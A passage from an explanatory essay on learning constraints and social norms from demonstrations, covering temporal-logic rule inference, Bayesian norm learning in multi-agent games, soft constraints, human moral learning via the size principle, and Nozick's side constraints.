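Skalse and Abate also consider caution about risk. A cautious agent may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. This preference can be represented by totals that rise more slowly as the original totals grow. They prove that no new reward can produce such totals for every conceivable trajectory if γ is at least 0.5. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, so the state in effect records the whole history.

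Their last type of task concerns what the agent could do, such as the rule "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as this rule, but apart from trivial cases, no single reward does so in every environment.

| What one reward has to express | Does remembering more help? |
|---|---|
| Ask before taking | Yes, one bit is enough |
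| Always move in the same direction | Yes, if the state includes the last direction |
| The ranking of all policies under a budget | No |
| Caution about risk | Yes, if the state records the whole history |
| Always be able to return, in any environment | No, because this depends on what is possible next |

### Judging whole runs

A designer who knows that asking matters can add the bit by hand. Otherwise, the learner can use a trajectory-level cost, which scores whole runs instead of single steps. The cost is 1 if the run breaks the rule anywhere and 0 if it does not. "Take" then has a cost of 1 and "ask, take" has a cost of 0, even if the state at the bench is the same in both.

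A constraint on whole runs can express any rule about runs of limited length, but there are far too many possible rules. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 possible runs. A rule may allow or forbid each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Putting the complete history into the state is also impractical, since two actions over 20 steps already give more than a million histories.

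Researchers narrow the choice with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use three operators that look back from the present:

- H *a* ("historically *a*") means that *a* has held at every step so far.
- P *a* ("once *a*") means that *a* has held at some step so far.
- *a* S *b* ("*a* since *b*") means that *a* has held at every step after *b* last held.

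The tool rule becomes

$$H\,(\text{take}\rightarrow P\,\text{ask}),$$

or "at every step so far, if the agent took the tool, it had asked". Under this version, one request covers every later taking. A workshop that wants a new request after each return needs the stricter rule

$$H\,\big(\text{take}\rightarrow(\neg\,\text{return}\;S\;\text{ask})\big),$$

which says that whenever the agent takes the tool, it has not returned it since it last asked. (The symbol ¬ means "not".)

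Other researchers use forward-looking operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which can express obligations such as "eventually return the tool". These operators need care. For example, under the standard meaning of "until", "do not take the tool until you ask" also requires the agent to ask at some point, even if it never needs the tool.

A program can turn such a formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events happen. The automaton for the looser tool rule has three states: "has not asked", "has asked" and "has broken the rule". Running the automaton alongside the environment and adding its state to the agent's state supplies the missing bit. A program that learns the formula therefore also learns what the agent needs to remember to follow the rule.

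### Comparing the demonstrations with random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot in a grid. The robot has to reach a yellow charging tile without touching red lava. If it steps in blue water, it must visit a brown drying tile before it charges. Tracking the drying rule takes two bits of memory, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has ever charged while wet.

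Their program scores each candidate formula by how much better the demonstrations obey it than random actions would. Let *p* be the share of demonstrations that obey the formula, and *q* the probability that a run of random actions would obey it. If *p* is at least *q*, the score is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and otherwise it is zero. Multiplying the score by the number of demonstrations and taking the exponential gives the formula's approximate relative probability.

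Suppose random actions would obey the tool rule half the time. Ten demonstrations that all obey it favour the rule over a trivial one by about 1,000 to 1. If one of the ten breaks it, the odds fall to about 40 to 1. A single lapse therefore only weakens the evidence for the rule, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's method it would rule it out.

The program chose from 930 formulas, all built from the four colours with a small grammar. It already had the rule about charging and avoiding lava, and had to learn the drying rule from five demonstrations. It recovered that rule exactly in about 95 seconds. The slow part is calculating *q*, which the program did only 172 times. When one formula implies another and the same demonstrations obey both, the stricter formula always scores at least as well, so the program can skip the looser one.

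This score uses no nominal reward, so the method is easier to apply but cannot distinguish a constraint from a goal. The robot obeys both "charge at some point" and "never charge while wet" more often than chance would predict. The program separated the two formulas only because the researchers had supplied the goal.

The method also needs a fixed list of candidates. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement by searching over automata, without knowing beforehand how much memory the task needs. The program tentatively labels runs as accepted or rejected by the rule, choosing labels that would make the demonstrations more likely, and then looks for an automaton that fits those labels. It can identify a task from one or two demonstrations.

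Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure how badly a run breaks a rule. Their violation cost is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted for the run to comply, with later steps counting for less. Taking the tool twice without asking therefore has a higher violation cost than taking it once. A robot can also use this measure when norms conflict. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) describes agents that obey as many important norms as they can, at the lowest violation cost.

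Kasenberg and Scheutz search the space of all formulas that begin with "always". Their program keeps a population of 100 formulas and recombines and alters them over 50 generations. It looks for formulas that use few symbols and have a much lower violation cost on the demonstrations than on random behaviour. It returns every formula that no other formula beats on both counts.

They tested it on two small environments, with three demonstrations of ten steps in each. In an environment with two states, the demonstrator kept trying to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. When the program used only the states that occurred, it usually returned a rule that was impossible to obey. When it also used the actions, it found the intended rule, "always be in the good state", in all 20 repetitions.

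The other environment was a cleaning robot with 77 states, and the true rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. In all 20 repetitions, the program instead returned two shorter formulas, "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". The second also explains the demonstrations slightly better than the true rule does. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas may be better descriptions because they produce the same behaviour. But the program had replaced a rule about how to act with a goal about the result, and the demonstrations in this environment could not have revealed the difference.

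Each repetition with actions included took about nine hours. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a reward function could also represent the intended behaviour in both environments, and that IRL would probably learn it faster.

### Comparing the demonstrations with a tempted agent

ICRL usually compares the experts' behavior with that of an agent that pursues the nominal reward and ignores the rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) combines this comparison with logical rules. Baert's doctoral thesis, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (2025), includes the paper and describes the method. One program first marks a step as forbidden, choosing it in much the same way as Scobee and Sastry's program chooses its next ban. A second program then searches for general rules that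 forbid the marked steps and allow everything the experts did. The first program adds every step these rules forbid to its list of bans, and the cycle repeats.

One test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, an agent that ignores the rule finishes in five moves, while a player who obeys it needs seven, and the extra moves are the evidence that a rule exists. The other tests used simulated road junctions, one with traffic lights and one where drivers give way to traffic from the right. Agents given the learned rules needed less training and never broke the norms, even while learning.

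The program considers only rules about a state and an action that can be expressed in the vocabulary the researchers chose. "Do not put a larger disk on a smaller one" and "do not drive through a red light" need no memory, because the current state includes the disks and the light. The program could learn the tool rule only if someone had included "has asked" among the facts that describe the state.

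Writing a constraint in logic makes it easier to read, but does not by itself let it depend on earlier events. *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, a later workshop paper by Baert, Leroux and Simoens, trained a neural network whose layers translate into "and" and "or". On one navigation task, the network produced the rule that the region with *x* below 10.9 and *y* above 7.6 is off limits. The overlap with the true region was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.81, 0.67 and 0.40 when 10%, 20% and 30% of the demonstrations ignored the constraint. Baert's thesis covers temporal logic and automata in a separate part on learning plans.

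*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) brings temporal logic into the ICRL training loop. It alternates between searching for a formula and training a policy to earn reward while obeying that formula. The search favours formulas that the earlier policies break most often. A formula scores zero if any demonstration breaks it, and long formulas lose points. The formulas describe when measurements such as distance or contact force must stay above or below a threshold, and *ILCL* learns the thresholds too.

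Training a policy on a trajectory-level cost is difficult because the cost arrives only at the end of the run. Cho and colleagues add the automaton's state to each step, then give the step the average cost of all the recorded runs that contain it. Suppose half the runs in the workshop break the tool rule. Walking to the bench occurs in every run, so its cost is 0.5. Taking the tool without asking first occurs only in runs that break the rule, so its cost is 1, while taking it after asking has a cost of 0. Without the automaton's state, both ways of taking the tool would count as the same step, with a cost of 0.5.

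They tested the method on four simulated tasks. Two involved moving between coloured regions and had 20 demonstrations each. The other two, wiping a surface and inserting a peg into a shallow hole, had 100 each. One navigation rule was to always avoid red and to avoid blue until reaching green. The program recovered this rule closely, learning a distance of 0.205 from red (the true value was 0.2) and 0.267 from blue (the true value was 0.25).

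It did less well on a rule that required visits to red, green and blue in that order. The example formula that Cho and colleagues report for this task has a different structure from the true rule, and 18.5% of the runs that obeyed the formula broke that rule. That share was 1.3% for the other navigation task, 0% for wiping and 11.2% for the peg task.

In new environments, all but one of the comparison methods broke the true rules in more than 85.9% of runs, and the exception often got stuck at the start of the wiping task. Cho and colleagues' method had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs on the peg task. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to a strict measure, which counts a run as a violation if any step breaks the rule, and partly to a training method that accepts some violations in exchange for reward. A real robot arm used the learned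 rule to insert a peg into holes at three new angles, after four hours of practice at each angle.

These results are good evidence that order matters to the tasks and that a program can learn some of that order. They don't show that a constraint captures order better than a reward does. The constraint learners in the comparison could evaluate only single states and actions, and Cho and colleagues did not test a reward learner with the automaton's state added. The calculation at the bench suggests that such a learner would do much better than one without that state.

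### When several rules fit

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length. With two events, "ask" and "take", and the operators "not", "historically", "once", "and", "implies" and "since", there are 954 formulas of five symbols, including the looser tool rule. There are about 1.7 million formulas of nine symbols, although many mean the same thing. Adding events increases the number further. Cho and colleagues start from only some of the state's measurements, because there are 860 of their simplest starting formulas when the state has ten measurements and 4,004 when it has 22.

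There are so many candidate rules that several usually fit the recordings, and the choice among them depends on the learner's prior. Suppose ten workers each ask, take the tool once and return it. The looser rule (ask at least once) and the stricter rule (after each return, ask again before taking it again) both fit perfectly.

The score used by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues favours the stricter rule, because random actions are less likely to satisfy it. If random runs obey the looser rule 60% of the time and the stricter one 50% of the time, ten demonstrations favour the stricter rule by (0.6/0.5)¹⁰, or about 6 to 1. But the stricter rule is two symbols longer. If each extra symbol makes a rule *e* times less plausible beforehand, the stricter rule starts out 7.4 times less plausible, and the looser rule ends up slightly more plausible overall. The two rules differ only when somebody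 takes the tool a second time, which never happens in the recordings.

Without other limits, the preference for strict rules would select a rule that allows only the ten recorded runs. The limited grammar prevents this in the robot experiment, much as the penalty for each extra ban does in Scobee and Sastry's setting. The choice of grammar is therefore part of the prior, even when the program treats all the formulas in it as equally plausible.

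More varied recordings can settle some of these cases. If a worker returned the tool and took it again without asking, that would rule out the stricter rule, unless the learner allows for lapses. A worker making the effort to ask again would be evidence for it. But if every recorded request gets the answer "yes", the recordings cannot distinguish "ask first" from "get permission first". To distinguish them, the recordings must include what workers do after a refusal, and someone must add the answer to the events the program tracks.

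## Can a learner tell a social norm from a habit or an obstacle?

Suppose crossing a lawn would save effort, but no demonstration shows anyone doing it. There may be a ditch too wide to jump, there may be a rule against walking on the grass, or people may never have thought of leaving the path. A standard constraint learner would learn in all three cases that the lawn is off limits.

More recordings of the same walk do not help a learner tell a ditch, a rule and a blind spot apart if all three remove the same routes. Each recording is equally probable under all three explanations, so a learner that starts by assigning them equal odds will still do so after a thousand walks.

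Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers any behaviour that their model allows but that is "infeasible or prohibited" in the real system, so it includes both norms and physical limits. Their car has a speed limit of 100 km/h and an engine limit of 4 m/s². Treating the two alike does no harm as long as the same car stays on the same road. A car with a stronger engine should still keep to 100 km/h but need not keep to 4 m/s². If the designer dropped every limit the new car can exceed, the car would break the speed limit.

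| Why people keep off the lawn | What a more capable robot should do | What evidence would point to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot jump the ditch | Cross | People with longer legs cross |
| A rule forbids it | Take the path | Onlookers object when somebody crosses |
| Nobody has thought of it | Cross | People start crossing once they hear of the route |

Recordings can supply some of this evidence if they cover several agents and places. A car's engine limit is the same on every road, while the speed limit depends on the road. If two cars accelerate differently everywhere but reach the same top speed on each road, that speed is probably the legal limit. The test is not conclusive, because some obstacles stop everybody, so it cannot distinguish a wall across the road from a no-entry sign.

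### Learning norms from a group

A learner with an accurate model of what agents can physically do only has to explain why they avoid things they could do. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) combines such a model with observations of a whole group. A Markov game extends an MDP to several agents that act at the same time, each with its own reward. The learner assumes that the others pursue their own rewards while mostly obeying a shared set of norms. A shared norm is a more likely explanation when agents with different goals all pass up a reward than when only one does, since a single agent might not want it.

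Formally, a norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 otherwise. A prohibition specifies a kind of action and a result that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move onto a cell with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation specifies a trigger, a result and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

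An agent *i* then maximises its own reward *R*<sub>i</sub> minus the expected cost of breaking norms:

$$R'_i=R_i-\sum_{\nu}P_i(\nu)\,C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h).$$

Here *h* is the agent's history, *P*<sub>i</sub>(ν) is its confidence that the norm is in force, and *C*<sub>i</sub>(ν) is the penalty it assigns to breaking the norm. An agent that is 60% confident in a norm and assigns a 5-point penalty to breaking it will give up as much as 3 points to obey. The formula discourages violations without forbidding them, but it keeps the norm's content separate from the motive to obey, so a designer can raise the penalty without teaching the norm again.

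The learner updates its confidence in a norm by comparing how likely an action is with and without the norm. Suppose an agent walks past an apple in someone else's territory, and taking the apple would be worth 2 points more than walking on. With no norm, the maximum-entropy model gives a 12% chance of walking on. If a norm makes taking the apple 5 points worse, the chance rises to 95%, so seeing the agent walk on multiplies the learner's odds that the norm exists by 8. A learner that starts out 5% confident in the norm reaches 30% after one such observation, 77% after two and 96% after three. If somebody then takes an apple, its confidence falls to 59%, so a violation counts against the norm but doesn't rule it out.

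Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated orchard based on Melting Pot, a DeepMind simulator for groups of agents. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly when few apples remain nearby or when the river is dirty. Coloured areas mark each agent's territory but have no physical effect, so only a norm keeps other agents out.

A newcomer with a list of 68 candidate norms joined three experienced agents who obeyed five of them. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn norms by trial and error needed millions. It also accepted many norms that the others did not hold. The table counts a norm as accepted once the newcomer's confidence reached 95%.

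| Steps observed | Share of the five norms accepted | Share of accepted norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

These averages imply that the newcomer ended up with about thirteen norms, of which four were real. Some of the extra norms were harmless because the candidates overlapped. For example, a duty to clean the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty already covers the case where it is more than 40% dirty.

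Other false norms came from circumstances. For instance, regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when it is dirtier than that. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A model of what is physically possible does not prevent these errors, because moving beside a filthy river is possible.

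The newcomer also made the opposite mistake of doubting a real norm. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to run after the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's confidence in this duty averaged only 0.4, probably because it took these failures as evidence that the duty did not exist rather than that it was hard to fulfil.

### When a shared habit becomes a norm

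Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan next simulated turnover among six agents, two in each role. Each agent lived for a fixed number of steps, and then a newcomer with only weak beliefs about the norms replaced it. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when lives lasted only 50 steps, but the cleaners' duty to clean the river did not reliably survive even when they lasted 600.

Only cleaners can demonstrate a cleaner's duty, so a new cleaner had just one other cleaner to learn from, whereas every agent can demonstrate a general prohibition. The agents also redrew the set of norms they would obey every 10 steps, including each norm with a probability equal to their confidence in it. An agent that is 80% confident in a duty and has to draw it twice in a row to finish the job will finish only 64% of the time. Each abandoned attempt makes the other agents less confident that the duty exists.

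In another experiment, three agents started with no shared norms. They tried out candidate norms at random, watched one another and gradually became confident in the same ones. Many of these norms served no purpose, unlike the cleaning duties in the earlier experiments, which had raised the whole group's reward.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call norms with no direct effect on anyone's welfare "silly rules", and argue that such rules can still help a group. A dress code, for example, comes up every day, while a more important rule, such as the one against theft, may seldom come up. People can therefore use the dress code to check, without losing much, whether the group still enforces its rules. If this is right, a learner should not reject a candidate norm just because it seems pointless.

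The agents that converged on silly norms could turn a coincidence into a convention because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm by compliance, as a rule that the whole group obeys at least a certain share of the time. A habit that everyone shares also meets that definition. Given an accurate model of the world, the orchard learner can tell a norm from an obstacle, but it cannot represent the difference between a shared habit and a rule that people expect one another to follow.

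Other people's reactions could help a learner tell a norm from a habit or an obstacle. The orchard experiments included no punishment or approval, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that their framework allows both and that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists. Suppose onlookers object to half of all lawn crossings if there is a rule and to 2% if there is none. One objection then favours a rule by 25 to 1, while a crossing without an objection favours no rule by about 2 to 1. Scobee and Sastry's program would treat even a crossing that drew an objection as proof that crossing is allowed.

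### When obeying a norm is costly

People also break norms that they accept, for example by speeding in an emergency. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) learn soft constraints and then ask how an agent should weigh them against its goal. Here "soft" means that each violation incurs a penalty, with no set limit on total violations. Their program fits a penalty for each state, action and feature (such as the colour of a tile) and subtracts it from the nominal reward.

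It converts each penalty *p* into a score for how likely the step is to be forbidden:

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p-\sigma)/\sigma}},$$

where σ measures how much the rewards vary from step to step. A penalty equal to σ scores 0.5, and one three times as large scores 0.88. Glazier and colleagues call ζ a probability, but a step with no penalty at all still scores 0.27. The score also depends only on the size of the penalty, so a muddy patch that everyone hates can score as high as a patch that is out of bounds.

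On the grid that Scobee and Sastry used, treating scores of 0.6 or more as bans produced fewer false bans than their method when there were few demonstrations, and about as many when there were more. The program also worked when moves went wrong 10% of the time. An agent lost 50 points for each violation and 4 for each straight step, so it should accept up to twelve extra steps to avoid one violation. Detours are rarely that long on a grid nine cells wide, so the soft constraints mostly acted like bans in these tests.

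In a companion paper, Glazier and colleagues learned penalties on one grid and used them as initial values on another, where the start, goal, coloured tiles and restricted cells were in different places. Across 50 new grids, the program learned faster and earned more reward than it did without the earlier penalties. Penalties on colours and actions are a better way to represent norms than penalties on particular places because they still apply when the map changes.

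Glazier and colleagues have the agent decide between the goal and the rule using multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people choose. At each moment, the agent attends to either the goal or the rule and compares each option with the average of the others. It adds up these comparisons over time, and similar options lower each other's totals. The simplest alternative is to average the preferences based on the goal with those based on the rule.

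Suppose a driver who is late can keep to the speed limit, go slightly over it or go far over it.

| Option | Preference when thinking of the goal | Preference when thinking of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Slightly over | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Far over | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Any weighted average gives the middle option, the compromise, a probability of exactly 1/3. The other two share the remaining 2/3, so the compromise can never be the single most likely choice. Psychologists have found that people tend to favour the compromise in such cases, and the psychological model can reproduce this.

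In 100 random grids, agents using the psychological model took shorter routes and broke fewer constraints than agents using the average. This is little evidence about whether their trade-offs resemble people's, because the demonstrations came from a simulated agent with the best policy for the true penalties. Glazier and colleagues leave experiments with people to future work. The designer also sets how much attention the program gives the rule, so the program does not learn that an emergency is a better excuse than impatience.

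### Norms that hold only in some contexts

Exceptions are easier to learn if the program can observe what triggers them. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, give the example of a household robot that should respect privacy when it enters a bathroom but not when it enters the kitchen. Their program learns a separate reward function *R*<sub>k</sub> for each norm and one more for the task. It also learns weights φ<sub>k</sub> that depend on the state *s* and the context *c*:

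$$R(s,c)=\sum_k \varphi_k(s,c)\,R_k(s).$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A norm with a weight near zero is inactive.

Adding the context to the state would also work, but it would make the problem much larger. If five guests at a party may each want a drink or not, there are 32 contexts. Ordinary methods have to consider moves from every combination of state and context to every other, which takes 32², or 1,024, times as much computation as the task alone. Guo and colleagues assume that the agent's actions do not affect the context, so their program solves one problem the size of the original task for each norm. With ten norms, this takes about a hundredth of the computation that ordinary methods need.

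In one test, a simulated waiter crossing a room to the kitchen had to serve guests in need and avoid disturbing the rest. The program learned from 500 expert trips to do both about as well as the expert. In a harder test, a supply car followed a marathon runner and had to drive to a supply point only when the runner stopped there for a rest. With five supply points, the program learned to help the runner while seldom getting in the way. An older method, Bayesian IRL, helped less often and never learned when to stay away.

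Context dependence can also help show what kind of constraint the learner has found. The waiter walks up to a guest who wants a drink and keeps away from the same guest a minute later. The waiter is able to approach, so a fixed obstacle cannot explain the avoidance. A habit still could, since habits can also depend on context. Guo and colleagues represent each norm as a reward function, so their program would give the same description of a waiter following a norm and one who merely disliked idle guests.

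### What people infer from a few violations

People learn norms from far less evidence than these programs, and much of that evidence comes from being told that somebody has just broken one. Such examples don't show how broadly the rule applies. If a child hears that it was wrong to take a friend's biscuit, the rule may forbid only taking biscuits, or it may also forbid standing by while someone else takes one. An act-based rule covers only what people do, while a consequence-based rule also covers outcomes they allow.

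Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people settle such questions by the size principle: if two hypotheses fit all the examples, the one that allows fewer possibilities is more probable. For *n* examples drawn at random from everything that a hypothesis *h* covers,

$$P(\text{examples}\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n}.$$

Their example is a die with either four or ten sides that lands on 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1. Each result has a probability of 1/4 on a four-sided die and 1/10 on a ten-sided one, so the eight rolls favour the four-sided die by (10/4)⁸, or about 1,526 to 1. Lopez, who co-wrote the 2016 study, gives a parallel from language in *Learning Moral Rules* (2018). Children aged three and four who hear a new word for one Dalmatian apply it to dogs in general, but those who hear it for three Dalmatians apply it only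 to Dalmatians.

Suppose half of the possible violations of a consequence-based rule are acts and half are failures to prevent something. If a child hears of three violations and all are acts, the evidence favours an act-based rule by 2³, or 8 to 1.

In the experiments, participants saw examples of people breaking an unstated rule and then judged new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the study, reports that participants who had seen someone cause an outcome extended the rule to similar acts. They extended it to people who had failed to prevent the outcome only if the examples included such failures.

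In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that people inferred an act-based rule from one example. Under the assumption above, the size principle gives odds of only 2 to 1 after one example, so people must already have favoured act-based rules. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this is because most of the rules people have learned are act-based. If nine in ten known rules are act-based, one example raises the odds to 18 to 1. To test this explanation, they first taught some participants three consequence-based rules. These participants were then more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing the outcome, so the preference for act-based rules depends at least partly on experience.

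The principle also applies to judging whom a rule covers. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) showed 480 adults an island with two invented groups. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then saw four ribbon-wearers from one group labelled as breaking a rule, and judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

| Share of islanders in the group with the violations | Odds for a rule covering only that group | Unbiased learner's probability of a rule for everyone | Participants who applied the rule to the other group |
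|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

People's answers shifted in the direction the size principle predicts, but much less than the formula implies. Partington and colleagues attribute the gap to a prior expectation that rules apply to everyone, but no single prior fits all three rows well. If the percentages reflect people's confidence, fitting the first row requires prior odds of about 240 to 1 for a general rule, while fitting the last requires about 2 to 1. In a later study, *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023), Partington, Nichols and Kushnir found that children aged seven and eight also used the statistics, while those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone.

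An ICRL program would have learned nothing useful on this island, because a third of the inhabitants wear ribbons and their behaviour gives no sign of a ban. The ban can be learned only from the labels. With the labels, it is also clear that ribbons are prohibited rather than impossible to wear, since some inhabitants wear them.

When a learner sees examples of violations, the size principle favours the narrowest ban that covers them, but when it sees examples of permitted behaviour, the same principle favours the narrowest set of permitted actions, and so the most bans. This is why Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, without a stopping rule, forbids everything the expert did not do. With both kinds of example, a learner can narrow down the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions from both sides.

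The size principle assumes that the examples are a random sample of violations. But parents may scold children for acts rather than omissions simply because acts are easier to notice, in which case the lack of scolding for omissions is weak evidence about the rule. May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A theory of moral learning also has to explain how people learn the rules against these omissions.

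*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, that a learner can know what a rule covers without understanding it. Someone who knows what a rule is for can spot a loophole or see that the rule should cover a new case. A learner relying on the size principle would miss the loophole until somebody labelled an example of its use.

### Language as a source of candidate norms

The orchard learner could find only norms on its list of 68, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated by combining a fixed set of conditions and thresholds. They suggest that in less artificial settings, a language model could propose norms and estimate how plausible each one is before the learner has watched anyone. It could also check whether behaviour complies with a norm written in ordinary language, or translate legal documents into formal rules. Their experiments do not test these suggestions.

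Language could help a learner make distinctions that behaviour doesn't reveal. For example, "keep off the grass" and "bridge out" signs may lead to the same detour, but the first marks a prohibition and the second an obstacle. Written rules also cover things that nobody is tempted to do, such as burning down a gate.

Watching people cannot correct a wrong initial guess about a norm that nobody has any reason to break. In the apple example, a learner that starts at 50% instead of 5% reaches 89% after one observation instead of 30%, but further observations would soon expose a bad guess in either direction. If a language model supplied the initial guess and wrongly attributed another country's etiquette to the local group, the learner would keep that error unless it could ask somebody or see how people reacted to a breach.

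## Do constraint learners recover process values that reward learning misses?

Recovering a process value could mean matching how people behave in the recorded situations, predicting what they would do if the incentives changed, or representing their reasons. Constraint learners have little advantage in matching behaviour, since in any one task a large enough penalty usually has the same effect as a constraint. The case for them therefore depends mainly on how well they predict behaviour when the incentives change. There is also an argument from moral philosophy that constraints have the right form for some values.

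### Limits on action and goals to promote

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that other people's rights are side constraints, limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. He contrasted this view with a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the goal is to minimize the total number of rights violations.

In one of his examples, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Punishing someone known to be innocent would calm the mob. Anyone who aims to minimise rights violations has a reason to punish the innocent person, because one violation would prevent many, but anyone who treats rights as side constraints must refuse.

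Under Nozick's rule for combining a goal with constraints, an agent considers only the acts that violate no constraint and chooses the one that best serves the goal. A CMDP with a budget of zero has the same form. The nominal reward is the goal, and the constraint removes options before the agent compares the rest.

Nozick also describes a weaker kind of limit. Somebody lends you a tool on condition that you use it in a certain way only if the gain exceeds a specified amount. That condition works like a penalty of that amount. Nozick says the object is still a tool under this condition, whereas a limit that no gain can override prevents you from using it as a tool in that respect. He thinks people need the stronger protection because each person is separate and has only one life. A benefit to others does not make up for what the sacrificed person loses.

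Critics doubt that the limits are so strict. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses Nozick of sliding illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick himself left open whether side constraints give way when obeying them would lead to catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* adds that he never explains why rights should otherwise always outweigh well-being. If side constraints give way at some point, a large finite penalty may describe them better than a ban. The argument for constraint learning is therefore strongest for rules that people would keep whatever they could gain by breaking them.

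### One broken promise or five

A program can learn a limit that no gain overrides and still miss a side constraint, because it also has to learn whose violations count. For example, a clerk works with one unreliable colleague. On ordinary days, the clerk could gain 3 points by breaking a promise but always keeps it, while the colleague breaks a promise whatever the clerk does. On an unusual day, five colleagues are each about to break a promise, and the clerk could prevent all five breaches by breaking one promise.

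| Day and choice | Promises broken by anyone | Promises broken by the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clerk keeps the promise | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary, clerk breaks it | 2 | 1 |
| Unusual, clerk keeps the promise | 5 | 0 |
| Unusual, clerk breaks it | 1 | 1 |

One constraint that fits the ordinary days counts every broken promise in the office, with a budget of 1. Another counts only the clerk's own, with a budget of 0. Both require the clerk to keep the promise on ordinary days, so recordings of those days cannot distinguish them. On the unusual day, the office-wide constraint requires the clerk to break a promise and the personal one requires the clerk to keep it. (The unreliable colleague matters here. If nobody else broke promises, an office-wide budget of 1 would let the clerk break one for gain on an ordinary day, and the recordings would count against it.)

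Both constraints give a CMDP, but only the personal one is a side constraint in Nozick's sense. The office-wide budget caps total violations, much as a utilitarian of rights would want. A constraint learner may therefore learn a constraint that is not a side constraint.

A reward learner requires the same choice about what to count. Suppose it learns a penalty of 4 points for each broken promise, which is enough to explain the demonstrations from ordinary days.

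| What the program counts | Constraint learner on the unusual day | Reward learner on the unusual day |
|---|---|---|
| Every broken promise | Breaks one | Breaks one |
| Only the clerk's own | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |

The program's answer on the unusual day depends on what it counts, not on whether it learns a cost or a reward. More recordings of ordinary days would not help a reward learner either. Breaking the promise on an ordinary day leaves the clerk 1 point worse off under both penalties, so the maximum-entropy model gives each ordinary day the same probability under either penalty.

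One recording of the unusual day would be much more informative. Suppose breaking the promise brings the clerk no personal gain that day. Keeping it is then 16 points worse than breaking it if the penalty covers everybody's promises, but 4 points better if the penalty covers only the clerk's. Seeing the clerk keep the promise would favour the personal penalty by nearly 9 million to 1. Such days are rare, so it would be easier to ask the clerk about one.

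Even a personal rule can go wrong when it is transferred to another agent. The agent in the recordings is the clerk, so the recordings fit both "the agent must not break its promises" and "nobody may let this clerk's promises be broken." A robot that learned the first rule would keep its own promises, but one that learned the second might break its own to make sure that the clerk's were kept.

Budgets also add up violations over time, but side constraints do not. Suppose the clerk has promised too much and will have to break two promises next week unless the clerk breaks one today. A side constraint still forbids breaking one today. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Consequentialism* makes a similar point about killing. I may not kill now to prevent myself from killing later, so a ranking of outcomes that respects this rule has to give special weight to the present as well as to me.

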